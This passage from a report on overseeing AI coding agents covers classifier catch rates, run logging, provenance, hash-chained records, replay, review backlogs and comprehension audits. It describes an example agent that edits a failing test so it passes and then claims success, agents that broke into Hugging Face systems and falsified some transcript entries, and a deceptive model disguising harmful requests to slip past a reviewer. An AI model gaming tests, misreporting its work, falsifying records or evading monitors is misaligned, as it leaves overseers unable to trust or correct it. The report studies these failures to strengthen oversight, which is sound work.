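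Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they can still check very little. At low effort, Opus reviewed 18 of the 90 patches without any visible reasoning and passed all 18, including six wrong ones. A team that lowers the effort setting to save money may get approvals based on as little checking as a tired person's.

Anthropic can also change the model behind the auto mode classifier server-side, so last month's test results may come from a different model.

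### Misses add up

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, and 25 of the 50,000 calls in a working week are dangerous. This rate of five per 10,000 is invented, but it is close to the seven denials per 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example. The next table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's tests to this example.

| Who checks the action | Catch rate | Dangerous actions missed per week |
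| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0% | 25 |
| People, at the testers' rate | 13.6% | about 22 |
| Classifier, at its rate on the 52 real cases | 83% | about 4 |
| Classifier, at its rate on the testers' commands | 89% | about 3 |

At the 83% rate, the classifier prevents most of the harm, but about four dangerous actions a week still get through. If the company ran ten times as many agents, about 40 would get through, and the miss rate would have to fall from 17% to 1.7% to keep the number at four. A classifier's speed lets it check every action but doesn't make it more accurate. Sandboxes and backups limit the damage from actions it wrongly allows.

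With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would also block about 200 harmless actions a week, compared with about 21 dangerous ones. Most of the harmless blocks would matter little, since the agent usually finds another way. But a developer who looks through the blocked actions would find nine out of ten harmless, and might start approving retries without much thought.

Claude Code notifies the user when it blocks an action, but an action it wrongly allows looks like any other until someone discovers the damage. A developer could easily go months without seeing a mistake and conclude that the classifier doesn't make any. Relying on it would then leave a developer worse off if they used to refuse nearly every dangerous action, but much safer if they used to approve everything.

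OpenAI's team warns against trusting its reviewer to stop a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check.

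## The case for recording every run

When an automated reviewer wrongly allows an action, people can find out what happened only if the harness or another program recorded it. Supporters of recording apply this reasoning to everything an agent does. They want every run to leave enough evidence for someone to reconstruct it later, because nobody can predict a run exactly and few people watch one from start to finish.

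Coding agents are well suited to having every run recorded. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but developers can build them to log their activity automatically, which arguably makes them easier to follow than human workers. A developer who fixes a bug by hand leaves little trace of the files they read or the ideas they dropped, whereas an agent's tool calls all pass through the harness as text, so it can record them.

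### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

The idea is older than most of today's coding agents. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined three ways for governments, companies and the public to learn who uses AI agents and what the agents do:

- Agent identifiers mark an output or request as coming from an AI agent, and may name the particular agent. An attached "agent card" could list its permissions, its underlying model and the people responsible for it.
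- Real-time monitoring analyses actions as they happen and flags or blocks the bad ones, much as Claude Code's auto mode does.
- Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs, so that investigators can trace harm to its cause.

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to store a log, which appeals to customers who want to keep their data private. But it catches only problems that a program can recognise immediately. It might well miss the rewrite run, because each action looks ordinary and the problem is the order of the actions.

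Chan and colleagues suggest that the company running the agent and the provider of an outside tool could both keep logs. If an agent sends a command to a database, the harness can record the command and the reply, while the database server can record which rows changed. Comparing the two logs may reveal entries missing from one of them.

Logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running, since some harm appears only months later, or after another agent has continued the work. Chan and colleagues wanted more research before any of these measures were adopted, partly because detailed logs threaten privacy.

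### What a useful record contains

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If the record lacks a detail that a rule depends on, the auditor can't decide whether the agent complied. A team therefore has to choose which fields to record before anything goes wrong. The table shows a reasonable set, filled in for the moment when the agent edits the failing test in the rewrite run. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

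| Field | What it holds | Entry for the edited test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Who or what requested the action, and for whom | The agent, for the developer |
| Versions | The model build and harness version | Both, as far as the provider discloses them |
| Inputs | The text the model received, or a link to a stored copy | The request, the project instructions and the output of the failed test |
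| Tool request | The tool and its exact inputs | Edit the test to expect a login that stays open |
| Result | What the tool returned, including errors | File saved |
| File state | A hash of the file before and after | Two different hashes |
| Check | The latest test or other check, and whether it came after this edit | One test failed before the edit, and nothing has run since |
| Retries | Earlier attempts at the same action | None |
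| Parent run | The run that started this one | None, since the developer started it |

Requests and results need separate fields because some requests fail. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) reports that, in logs of real coding sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log of requests alone would show all 40 as changes to the code.

Retries are worth recording because a test that passes on the third attempt, with no change to the code, is probably unreliable. A payment command that times out and then runs again may charge a customer twice. A record of the parent run links a subagent's actions to the request that led to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for preserving such links to the operator of the software that coordinates the agents.

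### Keeping results apart from claims

A useful record also separates what the environment returned from what the model wrote about it. For the rewrite run, a short version might look like this:

| Entry | The model's request | What the environment returned | What the model wrote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open the session module | The file's contents | |
| 2 | Rewrite the module | File saved | "An open page should count as activity." |
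| 3 | Run the tests | One failure: the login stays active after the user walks away | |
| 4 | Edit the failed test | File saved | "This test is out of date." |
| 5 | Run the tests | All pass | |
| 6 | None | | "Fixed the login timeout. All tests pass." |

Entry 5 supports the claim that all tests pass. The claim that the test was out of date is the model's opinion, and nothing in the third column supports it. The developer can also see from entries 3 to 5 that the agent changed the test after its code failed it, which the diff doesn't show.

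A program could search thousands of runs for a failed test followed by an edit to the same test and then a pass. It would also flag plenty of legitimate updates, so a person would still have to decide which tests were outdated, but they would have far fewer runs to read.

In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a similar separation for research agents. In their example, an agent claims an accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points for a new method, while the experiment log records a smaller one. Their format stores the claim, the log and the result of comparing them as separate items. A reviewer can then list every unsupported claim in a paper without reading thousands of model calls.

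The Singapore document also recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This may help explain a run, but it belongs in the last column because a model's stated reasons may not match what it did.

### Tracing code back to its source

Provenance is the link from a piece of code back to the request, run, tool call and test result that produced it. In Git, the version control program most projects use, the "git blame" command shows which commit last changed each line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

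Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft open format for adding this information. A record gives a range of lines in a file and can show whether a human, an AI or both wrote them. It can also include the model's name and a link to the conversation. To trace line 50, a developer uses git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then looks in that commit's record for a range containing the line. An optional hash of the lines helps developers find them again if somebody moves them.

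Because the link to the conversation is optional, a valid record may show only that an AI wrote, say, lines 1 to 50. The format does not specify where to store records or what to do when developers rewrite a project's history, which can leave a record pointing to a commit that no longer exists. The specification is also still rough in places, and its example record breaks its own rule for version numbers. Even so, several other companies back the format, including Cloudflare and Vercel, according to *Git AI*, a guide to one of the tools in this area.

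That tool, Git AI, is now part of OpenAI. It takes snapshots as people and agents take turns editing, so it can tell their lines apart. When someone commits the code, Git AI attaches a note that links each range of lines to an agent session and includes details such as the model.

Marks that identify AI-written code are easy to lose. In October 2025, Git AI had several known gaps: copying AI-written code to another file or moving the file lost the attribution, and running a formatting program could relabel AI-written lines as human-written. The developers were working on these problems. Until tools handle such cases reliably, a line without an AI mark may still come from an agent.

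Knowing that an agent wrote a line also doesn't explain why the line is there. In *TraceCoder*, Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026) built an agent that tries to record the reason. It writes a program, gets a model to create tests, and repairs the program when a test fails. It divides the code into snippets, and whenever a repair changes one, it stores the test's name, the repair round and the exact failure output. It takes this output directly from the testing tool, so the model can't reword it, and stores the model's explanation in a separate table.

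In one example, a program for writing Roman numerals produced IIII for 4 instead of IV. The agent added the missing entry to the program's lookup table. A developer who later points at that code in the viewer sees which test failed and what the program had printed.

Alssadi and colleagues tried the system on 30 small Python tasks, such as counting vowels or finding prime numbers. With the better of two model combinations, an average of 30% of snippets had a repair history. Oddly, seven of the 18 programs that reportedly needed no repairs still had a repair history for a quarter of their snippets.

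The other 70% of snippets came from the agent's first draft, so they can't be traced to a failed test. In the rewrite run, TraceCoder could link the edited test to its failure, but it could link the new session module only to the original request. This is a serious gap, because the decision to rewrite the module caused the problem. The system could also store a faulty test as the reason for a change, since some of the tests the models wrote expected wrong answers.

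### Shared formats

Each coding agent keeps its logs in its own format, and Khan and Kumar K S note that these formats change without notice. An investigator who wants to follow work from Codex to Claude Code therefore has to translate between the two formats, and the translation may stop working after an update.

Several general standards cover parts of the problem. OpenTelemetry, which many companies already use to monitor software, records each operation with its timing and the operation that started it. Its conventions for model calls and tool calls are still in development. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes which activity produced an item and which earlier items that activity used. For the rewrite run, OpenTelemetry could show when each command ran, and PROV could show that the final test file came from the edit in entry 4.

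Yin and colleagues want to keep these standards and add a layer for claims and evidence. In *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) propose combining file attribution with session records, so that one file can show both who produced the code and how. Their format has four kinds of entry: messages, tool use, reasoning and events.

### Detecting changes to a record

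A record is weak evidence if someone can alter it without being noticed. Developers can guard against this by chaining hashes, which means calculating each entry's hash from its own text and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version of this starts with a hash of 1. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number of letters in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The right-hand column shows what happens if someone changes the first entry to "Test passes", which has ten letters instead of nine.

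| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test fails | 046 | 047 |
| Agent edits test | 716 | 753 |
| All tests pass | 504 | 873 |

If the forger changes only the text, the stored hash of 046 no longer matches it. If they correct that hash to 047, the second entry no longer matches the first, and correcting the second causes a mismatch in the third. The toy version would miss a change to "Test works", which also has nine letters. Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

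The forger can still recalculate the whole chain. Khan and Kumar K S used SHA-256 to chain 42,398 entries, and their program wrote the entire file in 0.45 seconds on a laptop. They showed that changing one entry in the middle was detectable, but they didn't try rebuilding everything after it. To catch a rebuilt chain, the harness can send the latest hash to a server that neither the agent nor the user can modify. If that server holds 504, a rebuilt chain ending in 873 won't match.

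This precaution matters for coding agents because they often run commands with the user's permissions, so they may be able to edit a log on the same computer. A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an action that was never logged.

### Replay

Replay means running a recorded session again with the stored model outputs and tool results in place of new ones. To make this possible, the harness has to store:

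- the request, the standing instructions and the project files as they were at the start
- every model reply, including tool calls
- every tool result, including errors
- the order of events, the permission decisions and the harness version

During a replay, the harness reads each model reply from the file. When it reaches a tool call, it returns the stored result without running the tool, so it doesn't send an email or delete a database row a second time. It can recreate the contents of the edited files at each step by applying the recorded edits to a copy of the originals. Changes made by shell commands are harder to recreate, so the harness also needs copies of the files they changed.

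A complete replay reproduces the sequence of actions exactly, so a team can use it to test a proposed rule as well as to review an old run. For example, a team considering a rule against editing tests could apply it to last month's sessions and see which actions it would have blocked. They couldn't see what the agent would have done next, because it wasn't blocked in those sessions.

A replay can't show what a fresh run would do, because the model makes no choices during a replay. Suppose the agent rewrites the session module in one run out of ten and changes the settings file in the other nine. A replay of the run with the rewrite will produce the rewrite every time. To find out how rare the rewrite is, the team has to run the agent again with live model calls.

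### What 45 recorded sessions revealed

Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, applied their recording system to 45 sessions that one of them ran with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. The work included scripts for testing computer chips, websites and editor extensions. The logs contain 20,577 tool calls and 2,336 interactions, each lasting from one user prompt to the next.

In 893 of these interactions, the agent edited code. A program looked for any check after the last edit, such as running tests, running the changed script or opening the page in a browser. It found none in 224 cases (25.1%). Correcting for the program's mistakes gives an estimate of 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%.

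The agent also kept to-do lists. It marked 322 items as complete after editing files for them. In 186 cases (57.8%), it did so without a check between the edits and the mark. This figure may overstate the problem, because an agent might complete all five items on its list and then run the tests once, so a later check would cover items counted as unchecked.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a check. The first version of the program put the unverified share at 42.1%, largely because it didn't recognise some of the ways the agent tested its work, such as small throwaway scripts. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks. The agent more often ran the software it had changed (40.3%) or looked at it in a browser (20.5%).

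The log doesn't show whether a developer tried the result by hand, so the share of changes that nobody checked is probably lower than 23.4%. But the prototype recorded only whether a check ran, not whether it passed, so some of the "verified" changes may have failed their checks.

All the sessions came from one person using one product, so the percentages may not hold for other teams. That person also judged whether the program had classified the interactions correctly. The researchers haven't released the original logs, which contain secrets, so nobody else can check the analysis against them. The study does show that a record can separate an agent's claim to have finished from evidence that the work was tested.

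It also shows why timestamps are a poor way to connect sessions. In 24 pairs of sessions, one session read a file that the other had written, with a median gap of 8.8 days between writing and reading. A rule that linked two sessions if one started within ten minutes of the other ending found only six of these pairs. The prototype identified files by their location, so it could link two sessions wrongly if somebody had replaced the file in between. Storing a hash of the contents would avoid this error.

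### What records allow after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, then examined the agents' records with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged.

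METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs when agents joined the attack and how they divided the work, and reports that roughly 700 took part. Nobody could have learned this from the agents' final answers.

However, the reconstruction came late. The activity ended on 13 July, and the investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July. They spent six days there over three visits, the last ending on 16 August. They needed the extra visits partly because their first sets of transcripts were incomplete. The report appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the activity ended. That was too late to limit the damage, though the report may help prevent another incident.

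The investigators also had too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. They estimate that this used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Recording everything can therefore leave people with more transcripts than they can check, the same problem they had with the code.

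The records also lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and a server reset on 6 July had erased earlier messages. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified entries, though only on a small scale. This falsification is a strong argument for keeping the record where the agent can't change it.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since argued that investigators should have not only complete transcripts but also the ability to interview staff and run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations. A transcript can show what one agent did, but not how often other runs would do the same.

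For ordinary coding work, how much the delay matters depends on what the agent can damage. If an agent introduces a bug and someone can restore the old version, finding the cause a week later may be good enough. But if it deletes the only copy of a database, people can use the record to find out how the data was lost, not to recover it.

### Privacy, cost and missing entries

Detailed logs can expose secrets. In the raw logs that Khan and Kumar K S studied, 1,326 entries from 16 of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or access keys. Only 44 of these entries were user prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and tool inputs, so the agent had copied secrets into many more places than the user had. Some matches were probably false alarms, but 208 closely fit known key formats.

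Their system reduces this risk by leaving out messages, commands, file contents and tool output. A search of the resulting record found no matches for the same patterns. The record took up 15.2 MB, about 20% of the 76.1 MB of raw logs. That is very little for more than five months of one developer's work, so storage alone is a poor reason not to keep such a record.

The drawback is that a record without contents can't be used to replay the original session. Khan and Kumar K S report successful replays, but they mean that their program derived the same results twice from the stored events. For the rewrite run, such a record would show that the agent edited a test after a test run, but not what it changed. A team that also needs the contents would have to keep the full logs as well, perhaps for a shorter time and with access for fewer people.

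Chan and colleagues recommend giving each person only as much detail as they need. A manager might see totals, a researcher might see logs without names, and an investigator might get a named user's records only after giving a good reason. They also warn that information about agents can amount to information about their users. A complete log of a coding agent's work shows when a developer worked, what they asked and how often they had to correct themselves, so an employer could use it for surveillance.

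Keeping records for less time protects privacy but makes later investigations harder. Tools can also lose data unintentionally. In the same 45 sessions, a tool that loaded only the first 2 MiB of each transcript would have missed 48% of the data, mostly from the longest sessions.

Another gap appears when the harness crashes after a command has taken effect but before saving the result. The diagrams in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* show a partial remedy, in which the system records each action before taking it. If an entry has a request but no result, the developer can tell that the command may or may not have run. The harness also can't track everything that happens inside a script it starts, so a full account may need logs from the operating system or the outside service.

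### The legal duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This requirement has the same scope and postponed start dates as the human oversight requirement in Article 14, so it would apply to a hiring system built with a coding agent, but not to the agent's own runs.

The hiring system's logs might record when it ranked a candidate and what information it used, but not necessarily which agent run wrote the ranking code or whether anybody tested it. Khan and Kumar K S suggest that a record like theirs could help companies comply with Article 12, though they describe this as a rough guide, not legal advice. A company that wants to trace a faulty ranking back to the agent's work would have to keep those records voluntarily, starting before the agent writes the code.

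## Whether human review keeps pace with agents

The four views disagree most about whether people can review code as fast as agents produce it. A complete record of every run helps a team little if it has no time to read it. Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many changes arrive each week, how many hours they have, and how long each change takes to review.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose five reviewers each spend six hours a week on review, and each change takes half an hour. Together they can review 60 changes a week. If agents raise the number of new changes to 66 a week, the backlog grows by six a week. After a year, 312 changes are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks for review. The backlog keeps growing unless fewer changes arrive or the team can review more of them.

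Waits can get long even below that limit. Changes arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't save the free hours of a quiet Monday for a busy Thursday. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the load (the hours of work that arrive divided by the hours available), and c is the variation in task times (their standard deviation divided by their average). The first factor is 1 at 50% load, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the formula no longer applies, and waits grow without limit.

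A team can lower its review load by accepting fewer changes, as some open-source projects do when they limit pull requests. It can also add review capacity or spend less time on each change. An automated reviewer adds capacity only if it catches what a person would have caught; otherwise, the team is reviewing less carefully.

### When faster work lengthens the queue

AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task and still make the queue longer. Bartolucci and Vivo trace this to errors that reviewers miss. Most AI drafts need only a short check, but a few contain a mistake that someone later spends days repairing, and every task queued behind that repair has to wait.

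In an invented example, a person needs exactly two hours to do a task by hand. With an AI draft, the same person spends half an hour on review but misses an error in one draft in 20, and each missed error takes 20 hours to fix. The average time per task falls from 2 hours to 1.5. Putting these numbers into the formula shows how the effect depends on load.

| Tasks per 100 working hours | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI drafts |
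| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1 hour | about 4 hours |
| 48 | 24 hours | about 18 hours |

The person with time to spare ends up with a longer queue, because the rare 20-hour repairs lengthen it more than the time saved shortens it. But the nearly overloaded person benefits, because even a modest saving moves their workload further from the limit of what they can handle.

AI can also bring an overloaded team back within its limit, but only if the team uses it for enough tasks. At 60 tasks per 100 hours, doing everything by hand would take 120 hours. The team would have to use AI drafts for more than two-thirds of its tasks to get below 100. If errors slipped through in one draft out of ten instead of one in 20, the average AI-assisted task would take 2.5 hours, compared with two hours by hand, so using AI would increase the workload.

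The comparison assumes the number of tasks stays the same, which is optimistic for coding agents. If AI drafts led the first person in the table to take on 50 tasks per 100 hours instead of 25, the average wait would be about 21 hours.

### Why busy reviewers check less

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the chance that an error survives r hours of review is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. With p₀ at 20%, p∞ at 2% and κ at 2, half an hour of review lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 8.6%. Another half hour brings it to 4.4%, and a whole extra hour after that to only 2.3%.

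Each extra minute a reviewer spends on one change also delays every change behind it. This matters little when the queue is short, but as it grows, a sensible reviewer spends less time on each change and approves more of the safe-looking ones without checking them. Even diligent, careful reviewers therefore scrutinize changes less just when agents are producing the most code.

This is limited by how well reviewers can judge risk at a glance, and a risky change can look harmless, as the edited test did in the rewrite run.

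Few companies let a review backlog grow for years, because managers or reviewers act to reduce it. A short queue may therefore mean either that review is keeping pace or that people have stopped reviewing some of the changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

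To estimate how much AI raised output, the researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This design is called a staggered difference-in-differences because developers started using AI at different times. Comparing users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already unusually productive before they used AI.

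Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred model, AI use accounts for a rise of about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Roughly 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The estimate for this later increase is less certain, because productive developers also use the tools more.

The size of the effect depends on the method. Two stricter methods give average increases of 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for an increase is stronger than the evidence for its size. Output was flat before each developer's adoption and rose afterwards. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

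### Who reviewed the extra changes

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and would have needed about twice the time to give each one the same attention.

The table converts He and colleagues' percentages into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start. The counts are approximate because the percentages and the growth in volume may not start from exactly the same month.

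| | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 (89%) | 211 (68%) |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 (39%) | 65 (21%) |
| With no human review | 11 (11%) | 99 (32%) |
| With an automated review | 19 (19%) | 260 (84%) |

People did more reviewing than before and commented on more pull requests in total, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have a fixed amount of careful attention, which they now spread over more code.

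A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or talked it over with the author. Automated reviewers may also have dealt with the small problems that people used to comment on. Still, a reviewer with twice as many changes to review probably spent less time on many of them.

Waiting times are consistent with this interpretation. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that received written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent figure also rose through 2025 but then fell because more of them skipped the slow queue. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically.

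After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They didn't need more rounds of revision, but they drew slightly more comments. Perhaps reviewers found them harder to follow, or developers used AI for more complex work.

The company therefore added some reviewers and reduced human scrutiny of each change. Accepting fewer changes would have worked against its target, which was based on the number of merged pull requests. Another company could choose differently, so this case doesn't show that human review must shrink. This company's unlimited AI budget and explicit target probably put more pressure on reviewers than usual.

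### What merge and revert rates miss

A study by He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality when human review declined. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written pull request merged, its author opened more bug fixes and more new features in the same project, with almost equal increases in both. Authors therefore seemed busier in general, with no particular need to repair what they had just written.

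The merge rate is weak evidence here because it depends on the review process that changed. If reviewers approve more code with little scrutiny, the merge rate stays high regardless of the code's quality.

Revert rates are a better measure than merge rates because they reflect what happens after merging, but they count only problems that somebody notices and solves by undoing the change. In the earlier invoice example, nobody may notice for months that customers can see each other's data. By then other code may depend on the page, so a developer would fix the leak with a new change instead of a revert, and neither rate would reflect the problem. Nor do these rates include most of the security warnings that a scanner found more often in agent-written commits.

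The search for later bug fixes is also incomplete, because it covered only fixes by the same author within 7 or 14 days. The researchers had no information about which files changed, so they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier change. Fixes followed 45.5% of pull requests within a week, which makes a small increase from faulty code hard to detect.

However, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that agents had introduced. The data aren't enough to tell which, because the study didn't include the company's record of reported bugs.

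### More code, but not more finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard examined whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, says the sample covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers using AI produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

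TechRadar's article gives two different figures for the increase in comments on pull requests. The summary at the top gives 49%, but the main text gives 35% for comments and 49% for the time taken to review and merge. The 49% figure is correct for the time, which rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days.

The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. If staff numbers stayed about the same, each reviewer had only 8% more pull requests. Even that small increase could help explain the extra three and a half days. By the queue formula, these two changes would lengthen waits by nearly 40% for a team working at 80% of its capacity. Pull requests also received more comments, which suggests that each took longer to review, and that would lengthen waits further.

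At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers commented on a much smaller share of changes, and more changes got through. In Chen and Stratton's larger sample, comments per pull request rose, as did delays. Both results are consistent with a backlog of changes awaiting review. The first company mostly gave up scrutiny, while the companies in the larger sample seem to have kept more of it and waited longer.

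Review may not be the only reason for the missing output. Jellyfish suggests that requirements, design decisions and testing also limit what teams deliver, that companies have tried AI mainly on low-risk work, and that the benefits may take longer to appear. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest real increase. Neither TechRadar nor Jellyfish describes the comparison behind the figures, so it is safest to treat the link to AI as a correlation.

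*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, compared AI users with similar developers around the time the users adopted AI tools. Successive generations of tools raised the number of commits by 180% in total, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. These results support the idea that something after coding limits output, but they don't show that it is review.

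Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported a larger slowdown. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), it found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and the number of bugs rose by 9%. If both figures cover the same teams, bugs per pull request fell by nearly half. Pull requests also grew by 154% in size, so bugs per line would have fallen even further. Customers, however, care about the total number of bugs, which rose. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from others in ways that affect all these numbers.

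### Conflicting trends on GitHub

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before agents were widely used, with the nine months to June 2026.

Humans reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But these figures count every pull request equally, so the projects with the most pull requests dominate. Weighting projects by their number of active contributors eliminated the gap. Low review of AI-written code may therefore reflect practices at some very busy projects more than in the field as a whole.

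In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to about 1.8 for pull requests without detected AI use and 1.4 for those with it.

Reviewers probably paid less attention to each line, but not necessarily less overall. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so the total number of comments may even have risen. The line counts also include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to comment on. The researchers could detect AI use only when a tool left traces, so the group without detected AI use must contain some agent-written code, which may be why the two rates are so close.

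The 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter had the lowest review rates. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but less than 30% in the later months. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests also grew, from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" because they appear to submit work automatically, but nobody checked how much of it came from AI. Some of the work may just be updates to version numbers, which need little review.

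*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' work became more common. In its sample of public projects, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Perhaps people were careless at first and then learned to check.

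Whether agents' work gets as much independent review as people's work depends on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who starts an agent, reads the result and approves it could be counted as a human reviewer or as someone approving their own work. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no reviewer besides their author. The rate of independent review was higher for agents' work than for people's when the researchers counted this developer as an independent reviewer, and lower when they did not.

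Neither GitHub study measures whether a reviewer understood the change. A team could review every pull request and still have nobody who can explain how its software works.

### Testing understanding directly

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether human review keeps pace with agents at the leading AI companies, where agents already write most of the new code. An audit resembles an oral exam. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and question the people responsible for it.

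The process has several safeguards against cramming or bluffing:

- The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, and the meeting follows soon after.
- Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.
- The auditors ask follow-up questions and look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, not just on the day of the exam.

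The team has to know the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They need a good general understanding of the results but don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody can do that well yet. It is enough if one person on the team can answer questions about each important point.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the team's work until the team shows that it understands that work. After repeated failures, the responsible department can lose its right to release software and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and individuals aren't supposed to suffer in their performance reviews.

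In a hypothetical example, a team has built a program that tests versions of an AI model and passes the best one to other teams. The team lead says that the program leaves out any test run that ends early. An auditor asks to see where it does this, but the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the automated checks had passed.

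Auditing a random sample takes far less time than reviewing every change. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. Even if 17 audits all pass, up to about 16% of the work could still fail, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These audits haven't been tried yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or how long the exams would take. Auditors paid by the company might hesitate to block a release. An audit also tests whether a team understands its code, so the team can pass even if the code contains a mistake. The method would suit a login system better than a settings page, since an exam can take up to 90 minutes, plus the auditors' preparation.

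The audits would do little to directly reduce the amount reviewers have to read. But they would show whether the remaining review still lets people understand their software, which can't be judged from the number of approvals.

### What reviewers say

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and then surveyed others in July and August 2026. They received usable responses from 2,590 people, about 9% of those invited.

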